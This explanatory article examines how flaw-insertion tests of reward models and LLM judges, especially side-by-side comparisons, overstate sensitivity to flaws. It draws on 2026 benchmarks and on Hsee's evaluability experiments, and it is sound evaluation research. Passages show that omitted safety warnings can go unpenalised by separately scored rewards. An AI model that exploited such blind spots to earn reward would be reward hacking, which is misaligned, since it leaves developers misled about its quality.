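# Why side-by-side tests overstate how sensitive reward models are to flaws

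## What does a flaw-insertion test of a reward model measure?

A reward model scores or ranks responses, and developers use its judgments to train another model or select among that model's outputs. It stands in for human raters because training requires far more judgments than people can supply. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight language model, the reinforcement-learning stage produced over 100 million sampled attempts in four weeks, and each needed a reward of some kind. Training does not discourage a fault that leaves the reward unchanged, so developers want to know which qualities of a response affect the score.

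The flaw-insertion test is a common way to check how sensitive a reward model is to flaws. Researchers insert one flaw into a good response and count how often the model scores the clean version higher. The resulting percentage is easy to misread, because a model can score the clean version higher nearly every time and still barely lower the score of a flawed response when it sees that response alone.

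### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A scalar reward model reads one prompt and one response and returns one number. It is usually a language model with its text output replaced by a single numerical output. Its training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a human annotator preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

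$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $R$ the score. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) therefore note in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* that the scores have no clear meaning outside a comparison. The loss function compares the two scores, but the network reads each response separately. Some scalar models learn by regression on human ratings instead, and they also read each response separately.

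A generative judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to evaluate responses in text. It can give a single response a grade or a verdict, or pick the better of two. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested judges that compare two responses. They put the prompt and both responses in a template and inferred the preference from the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. Such a judge can compare the two responses line by line, which a scalar model cannot do.

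### The procedure

Suppose a user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a sore back, and how much. A good answer gives the dose, advises taking it with food, and warns that anyone on blood thinners should ask a doctor first, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The flawed copy is the same answer without that warning. The two answers form a matched pair.

The tester must **choose a quality** narrow enough for an edit to damage. Here it is completeness on a point of safety. The missing warning is a crucial omission, one of four kinds of corruption that *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses. The others are causality inversion, entity swap and operator reversal.

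A person, a fixed rule or a language model can edit the response. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) points out that removing a quality from answers that have it can affect the score quite differently from adding it to answers that lack it.

**Checking that nothing else changed** is the hard part. Deleting the warning also shortens the answer, so a reward model that favours long answers would lower the score for a reason unrelated to bleeding. Reflection AI, for example, had to subtract a length penalty because its judge preferred longer responses. Reber and colleagues suspect that much of the reported length bias in scalar models comes from careless measurement, which is a reason to check for the bias rather than assume it. One remedy is to make a control copy by deleting an unimportant sentence of the same length, such as the one about storing the tablets in a dry place.

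A language model asked to change one feature of a text tends to change others too. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked to rewrite a typo-filled film review that began with a vowel so that it began with a consonant. The score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the whole gain had come from the corrected spelling. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, since GPT-4o has edited both. This gives the right average as long as the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score. Side effects can also hide a flaw. If the editing model deletes the blood-thinner warning but also tidies the prose, the score may not change.

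The tester also has to confirm that the edit had its intended effect. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges of answers based on retrieved documents, includes an edit in its main analysis only if it passes five validation checks, one of which tests whether the altered value would change the answer.

When a judge reads both versions together, their order can sway the verdict, so testers randomise the order or test both.

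**Compute the detection rate.** For $N$ matched pairs, with $y_i$ the clean response and $\tilde{y}_i$ its flawed copy, a scalar model's rate is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[R(x_i,y_i) > R(x_i,\tilde{y}_i)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the clean version scores higher and 0 otherwise. Ties need a rule because an evaluator that ties on 60 of 100 pairs, gets 36 right and gets 4 wrong has a detection rate of 36% over all pairs but 90% over the pairs without a tie. The formula also discards the size of the drop, so a flawed copy that lowers the score from 2.1 to 1.9 counts as much as one that lowers it from 2.1 to −3.

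### How published tests build their edits

Jiang and colleagues edit responses on 15 named attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, informativeness and verbosity. GPT-4o first lists the words in a response that bear on one attribute. A second prompt then tells it to make a preferred response worse on that attribute, or a rejected one better, by focusing its changes on those words. The edits changed a good part of many short replies. Word-level edit distance averaged 0.65 and 0.61 on two datasets of short replies, compared with 0.31 on a third dataset with much longer answers.

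The main measure is whether the edit flips a preference, meaning that the worsened version of the chosen response scores below the response that originally lost. On the three datasets, at least one of the 15 worsened versions did so in 76%, 81% and 83% of comparisons. Because each comparison had 15 chances to flip, these percentages are not the rate for any single flaw. An ibuprofen answer without its warning would count only if it scored below the other, originally weaker answer.

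reWordBench uses edits for the opposite purpose. Wu and colleagues apply 28 transformations that should not change the ranking of two responses, including paraphrases, typos, spaces around punctuation, and renamed variables in code. Most of these change both responses, so any loss of style affects both equally, and the test measures how often the better response still wins. Swapping the answer format of mathematics problems lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. They describe this work as complementary to tests with edits that alter meaning. They also found that some transformations drastically changed the raw scores without changing the ranking. A drop in score after the blood-thinner warning is removed is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model is sensitive to the omission, because the score might have dropped after any edit. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) controls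 for this by running edits that should change a judge's verdict alongside paraphrases and formatting changes that should not.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, turn the same kind of probe into a training signal. They take a preference pair and use rules to strip surface features such as headings, filler or a confident tone from the chosen response. A variant must keep at least 55% token overlap with the original, or 85% in mathematics and 75% in code, where all numbers must also survive. The margin is $m = R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)$, and the counterfactual margin puts the edited version $y_k^{cf}$ in place of the chosen response: $m_k^{cf} = R(x,y_k^{cf}) - R(x,y^-)$. Over $K$ edits the sensitivity score is

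$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|m - m_k^{cf}\big| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[m_k^{cf}<0\big]$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of a flipped preference. Pairs with a high $s$ then count for less in training. With Qwen3-4B as the reward model, this raised accuracy on the hard split of the RM-Bench benchmark from 41.3% to 50.0%.

The two terms measure different things. The rejected response appears in both margins, so it cancels, and $|m - m_k^{cf}|$ is just $|R(x,y^+) - R(x,y_k^{cf})|$, the gap between a response and its own edited copy. In the flip term the rejected response stays. Put the ibuprofen answers into the formula, with the clean one at 2.1 and the flawed one at 1.9. The first term is 0.2 whatever the rejected answer scored. The second is zero if the rejected answer stood at 1.2 and $\mu$ if it stood at 2.0. (For Liu and colleagues a high score is bad news, since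 their edits touch only the surface. With a genuine flaw it would be good news, provided that the score moved down, which the absolute value does not record.)

### Four ways to pose the test

The same flawed answer can reach an evaluator in four ways.

| Test | What the evaluator sees | What counts as detection |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side test | The clean answer and its flawed copy in one input | It picks the clean answer |
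| Separately scored pair | Each version alone; the experimenter compares the scores | The clean answer has the higher score |
| Unmatched comparison | The flawed answer and a different answer to the same prompt, together or one at a time | The different answer, which lacks the flaw, wins |
| Single-response flagging | One answer alone | It flags the flawed answer |

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* runs side-by-side tests in which the judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro-preview, receives an answer from OpenAI's o3 and the corrupted copy in random order and returns "A", "B" or a tie. Jiang and colleagues' flip measure is an unmatched comparison, but they also ran a small test on separately scored pairs. They took 110 replies like "What do you mean?", inserted "the hell", and scored both versions. The rude version scored higher in 15% of pairs with the best of five models,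 30% with the next best, and 51% to 75% with three smaller ones. They chose the phrase because it had raised scores in an earlier example, so these figures describe a known weakness.

In single-response flagging, an evaluator that flags everything catches every flaw, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean responses wrongly flagged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar test. A small model wrote one response to satisfy a rubric and another to violate it, and a second small model judged each alone. The two verdicts differed in the intended direction in 37.7% of 493 pairs, matched in 44.4%, and differed in the wrong direction in the rest. Both models had about seven billion parameters and each response was written from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about stronger judges or single edits.

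The form of the test often depends on the type of evaluator. In *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in Mandarin answers, five reward models scored each edited variant alone, while two language-model judges compared variants in pairs. Similar percentages from such a study can therefore come from different tests. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which covers formal proofs, avoids this problem by testing its evaluators on the same injected errors in both pairwise and single-proof evaluations.

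### What a reward model reads in use

In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes the response more likely if the score was higher than expected. A penalty usually keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The older algorithm, PPO, uses a separate value model to estimate the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the value model and samples several responses to each prompt, as *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) explains. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update.

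Suppose the ibuprofen answer without the warning scores 1.9 and three other samples score 3.0, 1.2 and 0.7. Its advantage is 0.20, so training makes it more likely. With the warning, it would have scored 2.1 and had an advantage of 0.34. A test that scores the two versions separately would count this as a successful detection, because the version without the warning scored lower.

Methods differ in how they produce the rewards in a group. According to *RankBuffer* (2026), most methods that grade against a rubric have the judge score each sample independently, and the scores tend to bunch together. Reflection AI found that single-response scores squeezed each group into about a quarter of the reward range, so it had its judge compare every sample with a fixed anchor answer from another model. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline that compares all samples for a prompt in pairs and uses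 the win rate as the reward. Pairwise judging takes more compute, which is why *IRPM* (2026) sets out to train single-response judges. In all the pairwise schemes, the judge compares two separately generated answers, not an answer and a copy of it with a flaw inserted.

Best-of-n selection samples $n$ responses (Wu and colleagues used 64) and outputs the one with the highest score, without any training. In the group above, the answer that scores 3.0 is selected whether or not the competing answer contains the warning. Filtering keeps the responses that pass and trains the model on them. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes filtering with a rule instead of a reward model, where the system samples four attempts and keeps only the correct ones.

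Unmatched comparison is the test closest to how GRPO, best-of-n selection and PPO use a reward model. PPO is included because its value model's expectation reflects what other responses would have earned. Filtering against a fixed threshold resembles single-response flagging. Neither the side-by-side test nor the separately scored pair has a counterpart in ordinary use, because a flawed response would be compared with its clean copy only if two samples matched word for word except for the warning. Such pairs are sometimes created deliberately. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model degrade one attribute of an answer and adds the result to the reward model's training data, but a reward model trained that way still scores unrelated samples when it is used.

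### Where the detection rate can be inflated

The usual flaw-insertion test can give a higher detection rate than a reward model would have in use, for two reasons. First, a judge that sees both texts side by side can find the edit by comparing them. If it scored the same texts separately, it would have to notice unprompted that, for example, an answer about ibuprofen never mentions blood thinners. Second, the test uses matched pairs. Two ordinary answers differ in length, structure, tone and content, all of which move the score. A clean answer and its flawed copy share nearly all of this, so even a very small penalty can decide the outcome. Both effects can inflate a generative judge's detection rate, but only the second can inflate a scalar model's, because a scalar model always reads one response at a time.

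## How much easier is a flaw to find when both versions are shown?

A generative judge finds a flaw more easily when it sees the clean answer next to the flawed one. In three studies from 2026, the same judges scored responses alone and compared them in pairs. Seeing the responses side by side raised accuracy by roughly 4 to 20 percentage points when ties counted as half right, and by 26 points in one study when ties counted as misses.

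### What the second version adds

When the ibuprofen answer without its blood-thinner warning appears beside the original, the two texts match except for the missing sentence, so a judge can locate the difference before assessing drug safety. A judge that reads only the flawed answer has no second text to show that a sentence is missing.

The original also shows the judge what a good answer contains, which matters most for omissions. If the flaw were a dose ten times too high, the judge could check it against the usual dose of ibuprofen. A missing warning leaves nothing to check, so the judge has to work out what the answer should cover unless it can see the original.

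A comparison also forces a choice. If a judge grading from 1 to 5 gives both answers a 4, it may have missed the omitted warning about blood thinners, or it may have detected the omission and deducted only a third of a grade, which rounding then hid. The tie doesn't show which happened. When the same judge has to pick the better answer, even a slight preference for the clean version counts as a full win. A finer grading scale would reveal the small deduction, but it wouldn't help if the judge had missed the omission.

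### The two dictionaries

People also judge things differently when they see them together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both and said how much they would pay for each. Two other groups each saw one dictionary and read that the shop had no other. An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

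| | Dictionary A (10,000 entries, like new) | Dictionary B (20,000 entries, torn cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |

The group that saw both versions preferred B, and this was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Comparing the other two groups showed the opposite preference, for which the evidence was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between conditions was clear (p < 0.001).

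Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, while anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore rely on the condition of its cover. Seeing both lets them judge the number of entries by comparison. According to Chicago Booth's summary of this research, *Weighing the Options*, people who judge one option alone compare it with what they think is average for its kind, while people who see two options compare them with each other.

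In a second experiment Hsee checked this explanation by measuring how well people understood each attribute. He asked 112 students to set salaries for two programmers. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a language called KY, and the other had a 3.0 average and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, averaging 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs on a four-point scale. As predicted, the candidate with better grades got higher offers when each student saw only one candidate. The more experienced candidate got higher offers when students saw both, though the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.1).

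A missing warning is like a dictionary's number of entries, and a typo is like a torn cover. If judges weigh these flaws as Hsee's students weighed theirs, a judge that reads each answer alone could score a tidy answer without the warning above a complete answer with a typo, then prefer the complete answer when it sees both. This is only an analogy, because the students were asked to price dictionaries and programmers, not to find flaws.

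Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, worked out which differences a comparison exaggerates. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate, from 1 to 9, how happy they would be with a given number of buyers. Students who saw all the scenarios together gave 3.34 for 80 buyers, 6.26 for 160 and 8.54 for 240. Students who saw only one scenario gave 7.14, 7.57 and 7.86. The gap between 80 and 240 buyers was therefore 5.2 points for students who saw all the scenarios and 0.7 for those who saw one. Comparison did not exaggerate the difference between 80 buyers and none, because selling no copies is plainly bad even without a comparison.

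In 2021, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the 2004 experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and reproduced the poem-book result. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's public record of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed.

Hsee and Zhang propose that people who see only one value can tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. If the same is true of judges, a side-by-side test should exaggerate sensitivity most for flaws that leave the answer looking acceptable. For example, an answer that recommends a lethal dose looks bad even on its own, but one that gives four of the five sensible cautions looks fine until it is compared with one that gives all five.

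### Personalised answers, judged alone and in pairs

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for five language-model judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B. The judges had to decide whether an assistant made proper use of what a user had said earlier. Each of the 403 scenarios has a conversation (about 27 turns on average), a final request, and two replies. One reply uses the history properly and the other contains one planned error. In one scenario, a mother who has said repeatedly that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy asks whether the girl could use a gym's nutrition station. The faulty reply warmly recommends it. Other errors include following a requirement the user has since dropped and applying a preference from an unrelated task.

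A language model wrote the two replies separately and was told to keep them comparable in accuracy, completeness, specificity and style. They match in substance but not in wording, so a judge cannot find the error by looking for the one changed sentence, the way it could with the ibuprofen answers.

When the judges graded each reply alone from 1 to 5, they gave the correct reply a higher grade than the faulty one in 63.0% of pairs, the same grade in 35.9%, and a lower grade in about 1%. When they saw both replies and picked the one that used the history more appropriately, they were right 89.0% of the time. They chose the same reply in both presentation orders in 90.5% of pairs. Liu and colleagues caution that the paired view provides "an explicit contrast that is absent from the benchmark's target setting" and that the 89.0% "does not imply that evaluators can reliably judge a response on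 its own".

In the benchmark's main test, a form of single-response flagging, the judge reads one reply with the full conversation and decides whether it uses the history properly, too little, or too much. Most errors count as recognized only if the judge flags the reply and gets the direction (too little or too much) right. The public version of the paper withholds the individual figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

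| Judge | Errors recognised | Complete omissions recognised | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5% | 63.6% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 64.3% | 50.0% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5% | 65.9% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 15.9% | 2.5% |

The false-alarm rates change the ranking. Kimi K2.5 recognises the most errors but wrongly flags a quarter of the good replies, while DeepSeek-V3.2 recognises almost as many with fewer than half the false alarms. An evaluator that labelled every reply as overusing the history would recognise 67.7% of errors, more than any of these four, but would also wrongly flag every good reply.

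Recognizing an omission depends heavily on having a standard to compare the reply with. When Liu and colleagues showed the judge only the final request and the reply, without the earlier conversation, recognition of replies that made too little use of the history fell to 31.7%. Recognition of replies that claimed a preference the user had never expressed was still 74.9%, because the unsupported claim is visible in the reply. An omission may leave no such evidence. For example, nothing in the reply about the nutrition station suggests that anyone has an allergy.

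Highlighting the relevant turns of the conversation raised recognition by only 1.5 to 4.0 points, depending on the judge. The judge still had to work out how a good reply would use that information, whereas a side-by-side test includes the correct reply.

People did better at that step. On a sample of 100 scenarios, two graduate students, who also read one reply at a time, each recognised 94.4% of the replies that used too little of the history, while the best of the four judges recognised 63.9%. So a careful reader can find most of these errors without seeing a second version. The students recognised only 56.3%, on average, of the replies that used too much of the history.

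### Planted flaws in experiment designs

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used pairs much closer to the ibuprofen example. The team reconstructed experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and had a language model plant one methodological flaw in each, such as tuning one method more than its rival or using a metric that does not measure what the experiment is meant to test. The typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2.0% of the text. The team estimates that the flaw is real and consequential in 86% of the benchmark's 1,858 pairs, based on a check by reviewers with graduate training in machine learning.

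When shown both versions side by side, the two best models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, picked the original design in 86% to 88% of presentations. For a sample of 1,000 pairs, Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each design alone from 0 to 100. Each design received three ratings, and a pair counted as correct if the original had the higher average, with ties counting half. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than it had side by side. Opus 5 did best, at 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%; guessing would give 50%. Writing a separate rubric for each item did not close the gap. Ebadian and colleagues conclude that their side-by-side results overstate how well current models would evaluate research proposals in practice.

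The real gap may be wider than these figures. The team removed pairs that a panel of models got right side by side in both orders, which lowers the side-by-side scores more than the separate ones. Presentation order also misleads some judges when they see both designs, but not when they score each design alone. Opus 4.6, which had the strongest order effect, had the smallest drop.

Many of the flaws that a model caught with both designs in view were also different from the ones it caught when scoring each design separately. For each model, the correlation between getting a pair right side by side and getting it right with separate scores was only 0.17 to 0.26. A tester therefore cannot estimate the detection rate for separate scores by subtracting a fixed number of points from the side-by-side rate.

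### Ties between ordinary responses

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how much harm ties do on a larger scale. Llama models of different sizes, or with different instructions, responded to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Each pair consists of two different responses to the same prompt, with no inserted flaws. Showing them together doesn't reveal an edit, because the whole text differs, but the judge can still compare them and still has to choose one.

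GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, then compared the same responses in 7,000 pairs. A stored quality score for each response served as the reference.

| | Scored separately | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |

The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs where one response was better according to the reference. When GPT-5 compared the responses side by side, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the responses were close in quality to 94.1% where they were far apart.

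Two design details make the contrast look larger than it would in a stricter test. First, the 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones, in which one response was deliberately bad, and GPT-5 was almost always right on those. Second, the side-by-side prompt told GPT-5 not to declare a tie unless the responses were truly indistinguishable, while the other prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and no explanation. Some of the fall in ties must come from the instruction about ties.

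The scores tied so often partly because they depended mostly on the prompt. In the full set of 5,000 prompts, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts and 26% was between responses to the same prompt. For the reference scores, the split was 81% and 19%. Two answers to the ibuprofen question share a prompt, so any difference between their scores falls within the smaller share. GPT-5 also used only about 20 of the 101 available values, which made ties more likely.

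The side-by-side advantage disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge had to pick the best of four responses. Landesberg compared scoring each response once, which takes four calls to the judge, with comparing every pair, which takes six. He measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves. Picking at random gives 0%, and always picking the best gives 100%.

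| Judge | Four separate scores | All six pairs | Four pairs, to match the token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 (40 prompts) | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all six pairs used more than twice as many tokens and produced worse choices, so a judge that does better on two responses may still do worse when it has to rank four. By contrast, in another of Landesberg's analyses, which covered 3,741 prompts, adding up the available pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had verdicts for all six pairs. The stricter test is better designed but used much smaller samples. Its 79.8% for GPT-5 is also far above the 21.0% from GPT-5's separate scores on the main benchmark, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

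### Coarse scores or unnoticed flaws?

A judge that ties two answers may have seen the difference and rounded it away, or it may not have seen it. Some of the gap between the methods is only a matter of counting. In the personalisation benchmark, side-by-side accuracy was 26 points higher than separate scoring when a tie counted as a miss. Breaking each tie with a coin toss would raise separate scoring from 63.0% to about 81%, which leaves a gap of 8 points. With ties counted as half, the studies compare as follows:

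| Study | What differs within a pair | Scored separately | Side by side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One misuse of the user's history, plus wording | 81% | 89% | 8 points |
| Ebadian and colleagues | One planted flaw, typically 2% of the text | 68.8% for the best model | Higher for every model | 4 to 19 points |
| Landesberg | The whole response | 60.5% | 80.6% | 20 points |

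The remaining gap could still come from rounding. Landesberg tried to test this by putting GPT-5's scores into 20 bins, but the scores already took only about 20 values, so binning barely changed them. The share of ties moved from 65.1% to 65.2%, and recovery stayed at 20.7%. He concludes that coarse scoring is not the full explanation, but the test can't show that because it didn't try a finer score. He repeated the test on three other datasets, and their tie rates did not change either.

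His simulation is more informative. It holds the judge's underlying accuracy fixed and varies only the number of available scores:

| Number of available scores | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40.8% |
| 10 | 51.1% |
| 20 | 54.9% |
| 100 | 57.3% |
| Continuous | 57.6% |

A five-point scale, like the one in the personalisation benchmark, loses a lot of information. Increasing the number of possible scores from 5 to 20 raises recovery by 14 points, and a continuous scale adds fewer than 3 more. These gains assume that the judge uses the whole scale. GPT-5 could choose from 101 values but mostly gave the same few, so a judge with a finer scale may still not make finer distinctions.

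Averaging several scores is another way to break ties. Landesberg had the judge score each response five times on 500 prompts. With single scores, the top response tied with at least one other on 99% of prompts, and with averages on 29%. The judge's accuracy at picking the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. If the ties had mostly been concealing differences the judge had already noticed, averaging should have helped more. Rescoring only the top two responses when their scores were close reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20. Asking the judge to think step by step before scoring lowered accuracy from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts.

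GPT-5 was right on 78.5% of the pairs it had previously tied when it compared the responses side by side. Its separate scores were right on only 75.2% of the pairs where they differed, even though the tied pairs would be expected to be harder. This too suggests that GPT-5 picked up something from seeing the responses together that its separate scores didn't reflect, though the change of prompt may also have helped.

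Ebadian and colleagues give the best estimate for inserted flaws, because they reduced the effect of coarse scoring. They had models rate designs from 0 to 100, averaged three ratings, and counted ties as half. A gap of 4 to 19 points remained. Some of it may still come from models reusing the same few scores, but most of it probably comes from seeing the other design.

Judges that see only one version sometimes notice that a reply is faulty but misidentify the fault. In the personalisation benchmark, judges labelled 26.6% of the replies that made too little use of the history as making too much. Liu and colleagues read the explanations for all 173 of these verdicts. In every one, the judge cited something the user had really said but misjudged whether, or how strongly, it applied.

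Even with both versions in view, a judge can find the flaw and misjudge it. Ebadian and colleagues found that when a model chose the flawed design, it had often named the relevant problem but dismissed it as standard practice or given it too little weight. Hints that a judge wouldn't get when scoring an ordinary response can help. On 896 difficult pairs, telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design contained a flaw, and asking which, raised their accuracy. Naming the type of flaw raised it further.

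## When does showing both versions mislead the judge?

Seeing both versions can mislead a judge. In a 2024 test, one judge missed more flaws in long answers when it compared each answer with its clean original than when it scored the two separately. Later work found that judges often prefer one version even when the edit did not make the answer worse. When two responses differ in more than the flaw, a judge is more likely to favor the one that only looks better if it sees them together.

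### An early test with mixed results

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, built a set of 2,400 edited answers. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then damaged its own answers in 22 ways, for example by changing a year, misspelling a word or removing a key fact. Graduate students compared the damaged copies with the originals and accepted 1,884 of the edits as real flaws. The other 516 are harmless edits, either paraphrases or attempted flaws that the students thought deserved no penalty.

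GPT-4-Turbo then judged the answers in three ways. With plain prompts that asked for an explanation and a verdict, it missed these shares of the flaws:

| Type of answer | Flaws | Scored separately | Side by side | Scored against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 528 | 57% | 77% | 26% |
| Facts | 483 | 54% | 46% | 11% |
| Following instructions | 379 | 57% | 67% | 49% |
| Reasoning | 494 | 25% | 35% | 4% |

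Side-by-side viewing helped only with factual answers. But a miss is defined differently in each column, so the table alone can't show which method is best.

When GPT-4-Turbo scored the two versions separately, a flaw counted as detected if the flawed copy got a lower score than the clean answer. Equal scores counted as a miss.

The side-by-side count was stricter. GPT-4-Turbo saw each pair twice, in both orders, and had to pick the clean answer both times. A tie counted as a miss. On long-form writing, it picked the clean answer 121 times, declared a tie 190 times and changed its verdict 209 times when the order changed. It never chose the flawed answer in both orders, so the 77% miss rate reflects indecision more than bad choices. If every miss counted as half right, as ties did in the previous section's comparisons, accuracy on long-form writing would be about 62% side by side and about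 71% with separate scoring. On facts, the figures would be 77% and 73%.

In the third method, GPT-4-Turbo scored the flawed copy with the clean answer beside it as a reference. Any score below 10 out of 10 counted as a detection, so a harsh judge gets credit for flaws it didn't notice. Llama-3-70B missed at most 5% of the flaws in any row of the table, but it gave a perfect score to only 13% of the harmless edits.

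The prompt mattered as much as the method. Doddapaneni and colleagues tried five prompts for separate scoring and five matching ones for side-by-side comparison. Side-by-side comparison did better on facts with all five, and did worse on long-form writing only with the prompts in the table. When GPT-4-Turbo gave no explanation, both methods missed 73% of the long-form flaws. When the prompt named the quality to judge and added detailed guidance, separate scoring missed 86% and side-by-side comparison missed 64%. The separate scores in that case ran only from 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction, but a scale from 1 to 5 did only slightly better.

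With the best prompt for each method, side-by-side judging missed 12 percentage points fewer of the factual flaws but 2 to 7 points more of the other flaws. Its advantage on factual flaws is fairly reliable, while its disadvantage on long-form writing depends on the prompt.

Even the advantage on facts was uneven. With the plain prompts, side-by-side viewing caught 33 more factual flaws than separate scoring, but 31 of those came from a single category, in which a similar but wrong term replaces the right one ("magnetism" for "electricity"). For missing facts, the category closest to the ibuprofen answer without its blood-thinner warning, GPT-4-Turbo missed 65% side by side and 64% with separate scores. If seeing the clean answer were enough to reveal the gap, the side-by-side figure should have been lower. The other four pairs of prompts showed gains of 6 to 27 points, but GPT-4-Turbo still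 missed most of the omissions and could call the two answers equally good even when one visibly lacked a sentence.

### Harmless edits as a baseline

A judge may prefer the clean answer to any edited copy, even when the edit is harmless, so a detection rate should be compared with how often the judge prefers the clean answer to a harmlessly edited one.

Suppose a tester shows a judge 100 answers about ibuprofen, each next to a copy without the blood-thinner warning, and the judge picks the original 90 times. When the same answers appear next to copies that keep the warning and only reword the sentence about storing the tablets, the judge picks the original 60 times. The raw detection rate is 90%, but the missing warning accounts for only 30 points of it. A second judge picks the original 75 times in the first test and 10 times in the second. Its detection rate is lower, but the missing warning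 accounts for 65 points of it.

The baseline matters most when the judge can't declare a tie. A judge with no preference between the two versions still picks the original about half the time when the order is random, so it scores about 50% without detecting any flaws. The baseline can be higher if, for instance, the model that made the edits left the prose clumsier than the original. Testers have to measure the baseline using harmless edits about as large as the flaws.

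*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports both halves of this comparison for recent judges. Its benchmark extends the 2024 test to vision-language models, which read images as well as text. It includes written answers to questions about an image, and images that a model generated from a written prompt. In one flawed answer, the strawberries on a table become raspberries. In one flawed image, the word "Breathe" on a foggy window becomes "Braethe". The benchmark has over 4,000 edits, of which 992 are harmless.

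The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Khan and colleagues found that side-by-side comparison caught far more flaws than separate scoring, and they recommend it as the most reliable method. They also found it the least stable on harmless edits. The averages over the four judges, with the plain prompts, show how closely the two findings are connected:

| | Written answers: reacted to flaws | Written answers: reacted to harmless edits | Images: reacted to flaws | Images: reacted to harmless edits |
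|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored separately | 60% | 54% | 48% | 38% |
| Side by side | 84% | 85% | 67% | 72% |
| Scored against a reference | 81% | 77% | 73% | 66% |

When judges saw both versions side by side, they reacted to harmless edits at least as often as to real flaws, so subtracting the rate for harmless edits from the 84% rate for flaws leaves no positive difference. When they scored each version separately, they reacted to flaws more often than to harmless edits, by 6 percentage points on written answers and 10 on images. By this measure, separate scoring works better than side-by-side comparison, which is the reverse of what Khan and colleagues recommend.

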